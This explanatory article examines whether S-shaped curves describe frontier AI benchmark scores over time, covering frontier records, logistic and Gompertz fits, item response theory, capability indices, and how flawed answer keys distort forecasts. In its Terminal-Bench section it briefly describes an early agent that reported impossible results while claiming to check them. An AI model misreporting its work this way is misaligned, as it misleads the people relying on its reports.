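# Do Sigmoid Curves Describe Progress on Frontier AI Benchmarks?

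## Benchmark scores, frontier records and the sigmoid curve

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. On many benchmarks, the best scores have stayed near the bottom while the tasks were too hard, climbed fast for a year or two, and flattened out once few unsolved tasks remained. Plotted against time, these scores roughly form a stretched S. An S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid.

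Some forecasters fit sigmoids to benchmark results to predict when models will saturate a particular test. Others read the flat top of the curve as a sign that AI progress is slowing. A curve that predicts the end of a test quite well may be no evidence about the end of AI progress, so it matters what the scores measure and what the horizontal axis shows.

### What the tests ask

Benchmarks now test the most capable models on three broad kinds of task: writing software, reasoning about hard questions, and agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps on its own.

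The best-known software test is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented its 500 tasks as a cleaned-up selection from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and must edit the code without seeing the tests used to grade the edit. The edit must pass the tests that failed before the human programmers' own fix, without breaking those that passed both before and after it. In one task, the function kernS in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test runs the function on that input and checks that it returns the right expression.

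In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the same model solved 16% of the original SWE-bench. Professional developers had screened 1,699 of the original tasks, and the screening removed 68.3% of them, many for vague instructions or for tests that could reject correct fixes.

GPQA Diamond tests reasoning with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A sample question in *GPQA*, from the public evaluation code library Inspect Evals, describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy. The uncertainty for the shorter lifetime is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough. Random guessing earns 25%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*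 reports scores of 65% for PhD-level experts, 34% for skilled non-experts even with web access, and 96.3% for the top model, GPT-6 Astra.

Terminal-Bench, the standard example of a benchmark for agentic work, gives a model access to a computer's command line. Its first release, in 2025, had 80 tasks, each with an isolated software environment, a human-verified solution and a set of tests. One task supplies a laser measurement of a graphene sample and asks for the position, width and height of two peaks in a results file. The data are in nanometres, but a specialist would expect a different unit. An early agent looked for the peaks in the wrong place, reported impossible values such as negative heights, and claimed that it was checking its results for sanity. An agent must pass every test in a task to get credit for it, according to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

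Terminal-Bench has also changed, so scores on different versions do not belong on the same curve. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, replaced the first version with harder and better-checked tasks after users found faults. One old task required downloading a YouTube video, and a solution could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Artificial Analysis now lists a 66-task version 4.0.

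Software and agentic scores also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found gaps of up to 29.8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model.

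### Where the scores come from

Two organisations, the research group Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis, supply many of the figures in debates about AI progress. Of the 59 benchmarks behind its capability index, Epoch AI lists 13 as internal evaluations, 32 as external leaderboards and 14 as scores that developers reported. It runs GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified itself but takes its Terminal-Bench scores from the official leaderboard. Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its index itself, under common settings. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0. Scores generally count only a model's first attempt at a task, averaged over repeats where the company runs several.

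Scores for the same model can differ by source. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Scores from a single source may also not be comparable over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major scaffold upgrade in February 2026 that raised scores significantly, and its default graph now leaves out earlier results.

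### Building a frontier record

Most models do not have the best score at the time of their release, so the points on a plot of every score are widely scattered. Forecasters therefore usually work with the frontier record, the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls it the "frontier envelope" and computes it as a running maximum, going through the scores in date order and keeping only those that beat every earlier score.

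*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) includes dated leaderboard entries that show how this works for SWE-bench Verified. The table lists some of these entries, from April to October 2024.

| Date of entry | System | Score | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 12 June | MASAI with GPT-4o | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| 20 June | SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 33.6% |
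| 21 July | Amazon Q Developer | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| 20 August | Honeycomb | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| 24 August | Gru | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 20 September | Solver | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 16 October | EPAM AI/Run with GPT-4o | 27.0% | 45.4% |
| 22 October | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 28 October | Solver | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The record more than doubled in seven months. EPAM's October entry did not raise it, though it used GPT-4o, the same model that had set the record in June with a different scaffold. So a record on this benchmark depends on both the model and the scaffold, and it can rise without a new model.

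A record can never fall, so a lucky score stands until a higher one replaces it. For a system that solves about half of 500 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, while the step from 45.2% to 45.4% is one extra task. Records also leave very few data points for fitting a curve, and Krakauer had between seven and ten for each benchmark.

### The logistic curve

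The usual sigmoid is the logistic curve:

score(t) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is time. The floor is the level from which the curve rises. A natural choice is 25% for a test with four options per question, and 0% for a test like Terminal-Bench. The ceiling is the level the curve approaches but never reaches. It may be below 100%, for instance because some answer keys are wrong. The midpoint t0 is the date when the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling, which is also when it is steepest. The rate k sets how quickly the climb happens. At the midpoint the score rises by k(ceiling − floor)/4 per unit of time, and going from 10% to 90% of the climb takes about 4.4/k.

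Suppose a hypothetical four-option benchmark has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint two years after release and k = 2 per year. One year after release, the formula gives a score of 25 + 70/(1 + exp(2)), or 33.3%. A year later, the score is 60% and rising at 35 points a year. At that rate, a ten-point disagreement between two testers, like the one over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equals more than three months of progress.

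| Years after release | Logistic score | Logit, after rescaling | Gompertz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% | −4 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | −2 | 26.4% |
| 1.5 | 43.8% | −1 | 34.7% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 0 | 50.8% |
| 2.5 | 76.2% | 1 | 67.2% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 2 | 79.1% |
| 4 | 93.7% | 4 | 90.5% |

The third column uses the logit, a transformation that straightens the logistic curve. For a share p, the logit is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A share of 50% has a logit of 0, 88% has a logit of about 2, and 98% has a logit of about 4, so the 10 points from 88% to 98% cover about the same distance on this scale as the 38 points from 50% to 88%. The column gives the logit of each score after the score is rescaled so that the floor becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1. These values rise by exactly 2 a year, which is the value of k.

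Straight lines are easy to fit and extend, so analysts often work with logits or with the odds themselves. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted such a line to 14 SWE-bench Verified scores and found that the odds of solving a task multiplied by about 5.8 each year. Starting from 50%, that rate implies 85% after one year and 97% after two. But this method assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. For the invented benchmark, extending the trend in raw logits between years 2 and 3 gives a forecast of 99% for year 5, while the true curve is at 94.8% and has a ceiling of 95%.

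The logistic curve is symmetric: the slowdown after the midpoint mirrors the speed-up before it. Nothing obliges benchmark scores to behave so neatly. The most common asymmetric alternative is the Gompertz curve, which, as Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, describe, biologists have long used for the growth of animals, plants and tumours:

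score(t) = floor + (ceiling − floor) · exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

In this formula t0 is still the steepest point, but the curve has covered only 37% of the distance from floor to ceiling by then, compared with half for the logistic. The Gompertz curve leaves the floor abruptly and approaches the ceiling slowly. The last column of the table shows a Gompertz curve with the same floor, ceiling, steepest date and steepest slope as the logistic (k is about 1.36). The logistic reaches 90% after 3.3 years and the Gompertz after 3.9, so the choice of S-curve changes that forecast by more than seven months.

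### Four claims about S-shaped progress

When someone says that AI progress "follows an S-curve", they may mean any of the following.

1. The frontier record on a benchmark is S-shaped in time.
2. The scores that models can attain are S-shaped in the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training.
3. Scores are S-shaped in latent capability, a single number for a model's ability that researchers infer from its results on many benchmarks.
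4. Capability itself is levelling off.

Most charts illustrate the claim about time, but it is less secure than they suggest. Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the records on five benchmarks. By a standard criterion that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, the logistic did best on two benchmarks, the straight line on two, and the Gompertz on one, the programming test HumanEval. That Gompertz curve levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

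*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic curve with the logarithm of pre-training compute in place of time, using roughly the top 2% of scores at each level of compute. If compute grew by a constant factor every year and nothing else changed, an S-curve in compute would also be an S-curve in time. But on a hard mathematics test, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising from one period to the next.

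Claim 3 is partly an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes a sigmoid link between capability and score as a simple way to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach. Claim 4 needs a scale like this, with no fixed top, because a percentage score cannot rise above 100% however much models improve. Another candidate is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes half the time.

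MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, shows how the claim about time can hold while the claim about capability fails. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and only 91.8% for o1 in late 2024. Krakauer's preferred curve for the MMLU record is a logistic with a ceiling of 94%, though it beats a straight line only narrowly. Anyone watching only this test would have seen progress almost stop after GPT-4.

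Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, including much harder ones, and saw no such halt. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The step from GPT-4 to o1 added 5.4 points on MMLU, but on this scale it amounted to more than a year of progress at that rate. MMLU had too few questions left that could separate the models. A real plateau in capability would also have flattened the MMLU record, so distinguishing the two explanations requires results from other tests on which the best models still have room to improve.

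## Why steady progress produces an S-shaped score curve

The best models' scores on a benchmark can follow an S-shaped curve even when the models improve at a steady pace. In the simplest explanation, the benchmark's tasks cover a range of difficulty, with most near the middle, and latent capability rises steadily through that range.

Consider a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, where each task's difficulty is measured on the same scale as model capability. For now, we assume that a model solves every task at or below its own level and fails all the others.

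| Capability of the best model | Tasks at exactly this difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 5 | 5% |
| 135 | 10 | 15% |
| 140 | 20 | 35% |
| 145 | 30 | 65% |
| 150 | 20 | 85% |
| 155 | 10 | 95% |
| 160 | 5 | 100% |

Capability rises by 5 points from each row to the next, but the score gains 10 points, then 20, 30, 20, 10 and finally 5. Each gain equals the number of tasks whose difficulty the best model has just reached. The score is therefore the cumulative distribution of task difficulty, and it rises fastest where tasks are most concentrated. The gains shrink after capability reaches 145 because each new level has fewer tasks, even though capability keeps rising at the same pace.

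The S-shape comes from the hump in the middle column. If the designers had spread the tasks evenly across difficulty levels, the score would have risen in a straight line to 100% and then stayed flat.

### From single questions to whole benchmarks

Real models do not pass and fail tasks so cleanly. Item response theory, a statistical method for analysing tests, allows for this by modelling the probability of a right answer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the theory comes from educational testing, where it can be used to compare students who sat different exams. Its simplest version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a right answer at σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%,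 and two units raise it to 88%. A common extension multiplies θ − b by each question's own slope, so that some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

Analysts have to estimate model abilities and question difficulties together. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a question's difficulty depends on how capable the models that failed it were, as well as on how many failed, so the failure rate alone is not an adequate measure.

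A benchmark's expected score is the average of these curves over all its questions. If every question had the same difficulty and slope, the average would be exactly logistic. With more varied questions, the curve stretches out and is generally no longer exactly logistic. Even a benchmark with evenly spread difficulties now gives a rough S, because the gradual change from failure to success on each question rounds off both ends of the straight line.

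*Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, presents a theorem that supports the logistic shape. The theorem assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and that the number of right answers carries all the information about ability, regardless of which questions the model got right. Under these assumptions, the curve for each question must be logistic. Anyone who ranks models by percentage score alone implicitly makes the second assumption. But the theorem concerns single questions that share one slope, so it doesn't imply that the average over a few hundred unlike tasks is logistic.

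### The model of Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues use the same formula but treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model with C = D should score 50%. The more similar a benchmark's tasks are in difficulty, the higher its α and the steeper its curve.

Ho and colleagues assumed that scores stay near zero while a benchmark is too hard, then rise roughly in line with capability, and level off once the benchmark becomes too easy. A sigmoid follows this shape but smooths the corners where the rise begins and ends. They also cited David Owen's earlier findings that scores look roughly sigmoidal when plotted against time and training compute.

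The data came from Epoch AI and included 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method depends on overlap. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared only through a chain of other models and benchmarks. The researchers then used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula closest to the scores. The scale is arbitrary, so they fixed it by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit used no release dates or compute figures.

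The formula matched the scores fairly well. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. This is less impressive because the fit has 253 adjustable numbers, about one for every five scores. Most models also score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these tests are.

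In an appendix, they also replaced the sigmoid with a clipped line, which rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The clipped line reached an R² of 0.868 and the sigmoid 0.864. The two did about equally well in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest. The sigmoid did slightly better on two criteria for comparing models. So the data support a curve that is flat, then rises, then is flat again, but they do not show that the curve is logistic or even that it bends gradually.

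Epoch AI now calculates its index with a Bayesian version of this model. It keeps the logistic formula but produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval around each AI model's average. Least squares treats a five-point miss the same way whether the score is 50% or 98%. In the Bayesian version, each benchmark has its own level of noise, and the expected scatter shrinks towards the ends of the scale, so a benchmark with a scatter of 5 points at 50% has one of about 2 points at 95%. This is more realistic. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that builds a simple model from Epoch AI's public code, found that scores do tend to vary less near the ends. The revision represents the index's uncertainty better, but it does not test whether the logistic shape is right.

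### How long the climb takes

If capability rises by r points a year, the formula becomes a logistic curve in time:

score(t) = σ(αr(t − t0))

The midpoint t0 is the date when the best model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The curve's rate k equals αr. The score rises from 10% to 90% as capability grows by about 4.4/α points, which takes about 4.4/(αr) years.

Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. *A benchmark is a sensor* puts a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at an index value of 161.6 and a score of 95% at 176, which implies a slope of about 0.20. The table shows how long scores on each benchmark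 would take to climb at two assumed rates of progress.

| Benchmark | Slope per point | Points from 10% to 90% | Years at 14 points a year | Years at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 21 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.20 | 22 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 55 | 3.9 | 9.2 |

If capability rose by 14 points a year, the ARC-AGI score would rise at 74 percentage points a year at the steepest part of its curve, and the WeirdML score at 28. Progress would look like a sudden breakthrough followed by a plateau on ARC-AGI but steady on WeirdML, even though the models and their rate of improvement are the same. The ARC-AGI score would take as long to rise as the WeirdML score if capability grew by a little over 5 points a year instead of 14. A chart of one benchmark can at best show the product of the curve's slope and the pace of capability growth, so it cannot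 show that pace separately.

### When the tasks are unevenly spread

Benchmark designers choose tasks that are clear, gradable and hard enough to be interesting, which doesn't guarantee that task difficulty follows a bell curve. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), capable models usually solve a large share of the items quickly, while a small "hard tail" stays unsolved for a long time. Suppose models solved the 100 invented tasks in successive batches of 5, 40, 25, 15, 8, 4 and 3. The score would then go from 5% to 45%, 70%, 85%, 93%, 97% and 100%, rising quickly at first and then slowing gradually, much like a Gompertz curve. A forecaster who fitted a symmetric logistic to the early scores would predict saturation earlier than it happens. Faulty tasks that no model can pass lengthen the tail further.

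A fitted curve can mislead more when a benchmark's tasks cluster around two difficulties. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of 130 and half 160, and each half has the slope of ARC-AGI. As capability goes from 125 to 135, the score rises from 13% to 37%. From 140 to 150 it rises only from 45% to 55%, because the models have finished most of the easy half and can do little of the hard half. It then rises from 63% to 87% between 155 and 165. If capability grows by 14 points a year, the slow stretch from 140 to 150 would last more than eight months, and a curve fitted during that time could easily put the ceiling near 50%.

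*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that items were nearly uniform in difficulty and slope on one benchmark but varied widely in both on another. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the difficulty of 820 items. The strongest model tested had an ability of about 1.63, and many items were harder than that. The rest of the benchmark's score curve will depend on how the difficulties of those harder items are spread, and past scores contain little information about that.

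*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* compares each benchmark's item difficulties with an even spread from easiest to hardest. Scores on a benchmark with evenly spread difficulties would climb in a nearly straight line with rounded ends, more like the clipped line than the logistic.

### When progress is not steady

A change in the pace of progress makes the score curve asymmetric even if task difficulty is distributed symmetrically. Using ARC-AGI's slope again, if capability rises by 7 points a year until the score reaches 50% and by 14 points a year after that, the score takes 18 months to climb from 10% to 50% but only nine months to climb from 50% to 90%. A symmetric curve fitted to the lower half would forecast 90% nine months too late. A slowdown would instead stretch out the top of the curve, as a tail of hard tasks also does.

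The assumption of a steady pace is only approximate, since Ho and colleagues estimate that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. But a change in the models can be hard to distinguish from a change in the tasks. Scores on METR's timed software tasks also began to climb faster in 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this happened at a score of around 25%, just as models were moving from one collection of very short tasks to another of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, scores would climb faster there even if progress were constant.

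The premise also simplifies capability to one number. SWE-bench Verified was one of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues' formula fitted badly. The formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Some developers seem to have put more effort into code and others into vision. Scores on a benchmark that mainly tests one skill will follow progress in that skill, which may speed up while average capability stays on trend.

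*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaced the single capability with four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a one-number index. The comparison is a bit unfair to the one-number index, because the data included human test-takers, for whom some tests are trivial that are hard for models, and others are hard that are easy for models. The four skills were also difficult to identify with only 6% of the possible scores available, and the method settled on one set of skills only with added assumptions about how human groups and successive models should rank. Still, a steady rise in one general capability does not guarantee a steady rise in whatever a particular benchmark tests.

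### Task lengths and the Gaussian curve

Difficulty can also be measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. If a task's difficulty is the logarithm of that time, and a model's capability is the logarithm of its time horizon, then a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals counts as steady progress.

Many quantities that vary by large factors roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal, or Gaussian, distribution. If task lengths are lognormal and a model solves every task shorter than its time horizon h, its score is the share of the bell that lies below ln h:

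score = Φ((ln h − μ)/s)

Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve, μ is the logarithm of the median task length, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the task lengths. This is also an S-curve, but not a logistic one.

For example, suppose the median task takes an hour, about two-thirds of the tasks take between 15 minutes and four hours, and the time horizon doubles every six months. One year after the midpoint, the Gaussian curve is at 84%, and a logistic curve with the same midpoint and maximum slope is at 83%. After two years, they are at 97.7% and 96.0%. The Gaussian curve reaches 99% after 2.3 years, and the logistic curve reaches it after 2.9.

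The two curves differ mainly where the evidence is weakest. On a 500-task benchmark, the gap at two years is eight or nine tasks, which a handful of faulty tasks could hide. In practice the gap should be even smaller, because models fail some short tasks and pass some long ones. METR assumes that the chance of success follows a falling logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Averaging such curves over a bell-shaped spread of tasks gives a mixture of the two shapes, with longer tails than a Gaussian.

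### Must every benchmark have the same curve?

The link function converts capability into a benchmark score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a logistic link for every benchmark, and only its position and slope can vary. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that this choice, more than the data, determines what counts as a big or small step in capability. Under a logistic link, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. It is hard to see why that should hold for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks alike.

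The essay accepts that replacing the logistic with another curve for all benchmarks at once would matter little. The gaps between particular models would change, but the overall upward trend would remain. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The problem is more serious if each benchmark can have its own curve, because the scores then determine only the order of the models. Any stretching or squeezing of the capability scale that preserves this order fits equally well, so words like "steady", "faster" and "slower" lose their meaning.

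This is a practical concern because, as the essay points out, developers design new benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so the tests change along with what they measure. The essay estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The formula can attribute that change to the benchmarks rather than the models only under the assumption that all the curves have the same basic shape.

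Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140, but it does not claim that other things people care about rise in proportion. *A benchmark is a sensor* reports that sigmoids fit the benchmarks it examined pretty well, and the similar performance of the clipped line suggests that predictions do not depend much on the exact link. These replies support the index as a practical summary but don't establish that its points are equal steps.

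Stanford AIMS Lab describes a better test. A person who answers the same question a hundred times will remember it, but an AI model can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure its chance of success directly. They can then check whether one ability per model and one difficulty per question explain all these chances, without assuming the shape of the curve that relates them. Passing this test would justify treating differences in ability as real quantities for that set of models and questions. However, the ECI has a separate slope for each benchmark, and the chapter concludes that a statistical model with separate slopes has equal intervals only "by parametric stipulation", meaning that the formula makes them equal.

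### The circularity problem

Epoch AI publishes a chart that plots benchmark scores against the ECI, with a logistic curve through the points for each benchmark. Epoch calculated the ECI from those same scores, using a formula that assumes logistic curves, so the chart can't prove that scores are logistic in capability.

With a single benchmark, the reasoning would be completely circular. Anyone could define a model's capability as the logit of its score, plot the score against that capability, and get a perfect logistic curve from any data. Defining capability with the clipped line instead would give a perfect straight line between 0% and 100% from the same data.

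Fitting many benchmarks together is more informative because one capability number has to account for all of a model's scores, and it can fail to, as it does on GeoBench. A good fit is therefore evidence that models rank similarly across benchmarks and that the gaps between them are reasonably consistent, but it is not independent evidence for the logistic shape. A fairer check would be to leave out one benchmark, estimate capability from the others, and plot that benchmark's scores against the estimates, though the capability scale would still depend on the logistic curves assumed for the other benchmarks.

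Ho and colleagues compared their capability index with the logarithm of METR's time horizon and found an R² of 0.85. This supports the idea that both measure something general. But METR's calculation also uses a logistic link, so the agreement does not settle whether scores follow an S-shaped curve. Evidence for that shape has to come from plotting scores against a quantity that was not derived using logistic curves, such as calendar time or training compute.

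### Reading too much into a flat top

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post, is a clear example of how the S-curve can mislead. It examines a chart of GPQA Diamond scores that run from about 12% to about 94%, with an exponential trend line that abruptly turns flat at 100%. The post is right that an exponential makes no sense for a score with a maximum, and that a logistic would fit better. But it then concludes that the chart, taken at face value, is evidence for "logistic, slowing improvement in AI".

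Annual gains in score can shrink even when capability rises steadily. Take a hypothetical four-option test with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and the same slope as ARC-AGI. If capability rises by exactly 14 points a year, the score goes from 62.5% at the midpoint to 96.2% a year later and 99.8% the year after that. The annual gain in score falls from 34 percentage points to less than 4, although the models improve equally in both years.

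The post notes that GPQA Diamond might mislead because of its ceiling, and turns to three other benchmarks. But these also report percentages, so a slowdown near the top of any of them could have the same explanation. High scores also measure capability poorly. *A benchmark is a sensor* reports that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. To find a real slowdown near the top of a GPQA chart, one would need to know how hard the remaining questions are and show that models were taking longer to solve them than their difficulty could explain.

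## What sets a benchmark's ceiling

Many benchmarks have faults that would keep even a perfect model from a full score, which lowers the ceiling of the score curve. Some answer keys are wrong, some questions have two defensible answers, and some programming tasks have tests that reject correct code, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified.

How much a faulty question lowers a benchmark's ceiling depends on the type of fault. Suppose 6% of the questions on a four-option test are faulty. If the answer key is wrong on all of them, a perfect model loses all 6% and scores 94%. If each has two defensible options but only one is marked correct, the model should pick that one about half the time and score 97%. If none of the options is right, the model has to guess and scores about 95.5%.

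Models can also score above this kind of ceiling. A model trained on the test and its answer key may have memorised the wrong answers along with the right ones. A record score well above the share of sound questions therefore suggests leaked answers rather than greater ability.

On a benchmark with four answer options, guessing puts the bottom of the curve at 25%. A model that knows a share x of the answers and guesses the rest scores 25% + 75% × x, so a score of 40% means that it knows only a fifth of the answers. The midpoint of the curve is at 62.5%. If the growth rate k is 2 per year, a forecaster who takes the date of the first 50% score as the midpoint is about four months too early.

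### What audits have found

Checking every question by hand is slow, so Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses models' results to find questions that may be flawed. It flags questions with an odd pattern of right and wrong answers, such as those that strong models miss and weak ones get right. A language model reviews the flagged questions first, and human experts then check them. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked most suspect proved to be flawed. That figure measures how accurately the method finds flawed questions, not how common they are in a benchmark.

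The overall rate of flaws is less certain. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article on the same research, reports that 5% could have serious flaws, but it is unclear whether this means 5% of benchmarks or of questions. The article refers to thousands of benchmarks and the team's own account to nine, so the figure may be a share of questions. If so, a typical ceiling would be around 95%.

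An audit at Google found far more faults in a set of questions before they were published. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of tasks that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had failed. Each family of questions has an original and four variants that change details such as names or layout. Four people tried each of the 315 originals, and the team kept the 251 families whose original at least three people had solved. Reviewers then checked the originals, the variants and the grading, and threw out 115 of the 251 families (46%) for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

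The 46% is not an error rate per question, because one faulty original was enough to remove a whole family. How the team chose its questions probably raised the figure too. Models score poorly on questions with wrong answer keys as well as on hard ones, so collecting questions that models fail also brings in faulty ones.

In an earlier check, a reviewer went through the 248 wrong answers that people had given to the original questions and blamed the question in only four cases. The later audit also covered the variants and the grading, but the difference in results is still a reason to distrust a low error rate from a quick check. The audited version seems to have far fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.2, acting as a judge, considered about 3% of the models' answers that were marked wrong to be possibly right, or about 0.3% of all answers.

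In 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The initiative widened Epoch AI's earlier work reviewing individual benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. It sorts benchmarks into three categories: verified, flawed and not enough information. Forecasters can use these labels to identify flawed benchmarks, but they would need an error rate to know where to put the ceiling.

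### How a 6% error rate distorts a fit

In a hypothetical test with no guessing, 6% of the answer keys are wrong. The share of correctly keyed questions that the best model solves follows a logistic curve with a midpoint two years after the test's release and a growth rate of k = 2 per year. The score is 94% of that share, so it is 47% after two years, 82.8% after three, 92.3% after four and 93.8% after five.

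A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% takes one score per year, converts each score to a logit and fits a straight line. The result depends on which years the forecaster has scores for.

| Scores used | Fitted midpoint (true value 2.00) | Fitted k (true value 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 2 | 2.06 | 1.97 |
| Years 0 to 4 | 2.26 | 1.67 |
| Years 2 to 6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |

A fit to only the early scores places the midpoint just three weeks late, but its forecast reaches 95% about three and a half years after release, when the true score is 90%. The true score never reaches 95%.

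Scores from the flat top make the fitted line too shallow. This moves the midpoint earlier or later, depending on where most of the data lie, because a fitted line always passes through the average of its points. In years 0 to 4 that average is below 50%, so the shallower line crosses 50% three months later. In years 2 to 6 the average is well above 50%, so the line crosses almost nine months too early.

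The error in k is more serious. In the last row, the climb from 10% to 90% appears to take 6.4 years but takes 2.2. A forecaster could easily mistake this for slow progress in the models, when the cause is wrong answers in 6% of the answer key.

### The scoring rule

Even with perfect answer keys, the level at which scores flatten depends on what counts as success. The final version of Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times and estimated scores under several scoring rules.

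| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries, four at each question in a family | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| A right answer on a single try | 97.8% | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| Four right answers in four tries at one question | 97.5% | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Sixteen right answers in 16 tries, four at each question in a family | 92.4% | 63.0% | 25.6% |

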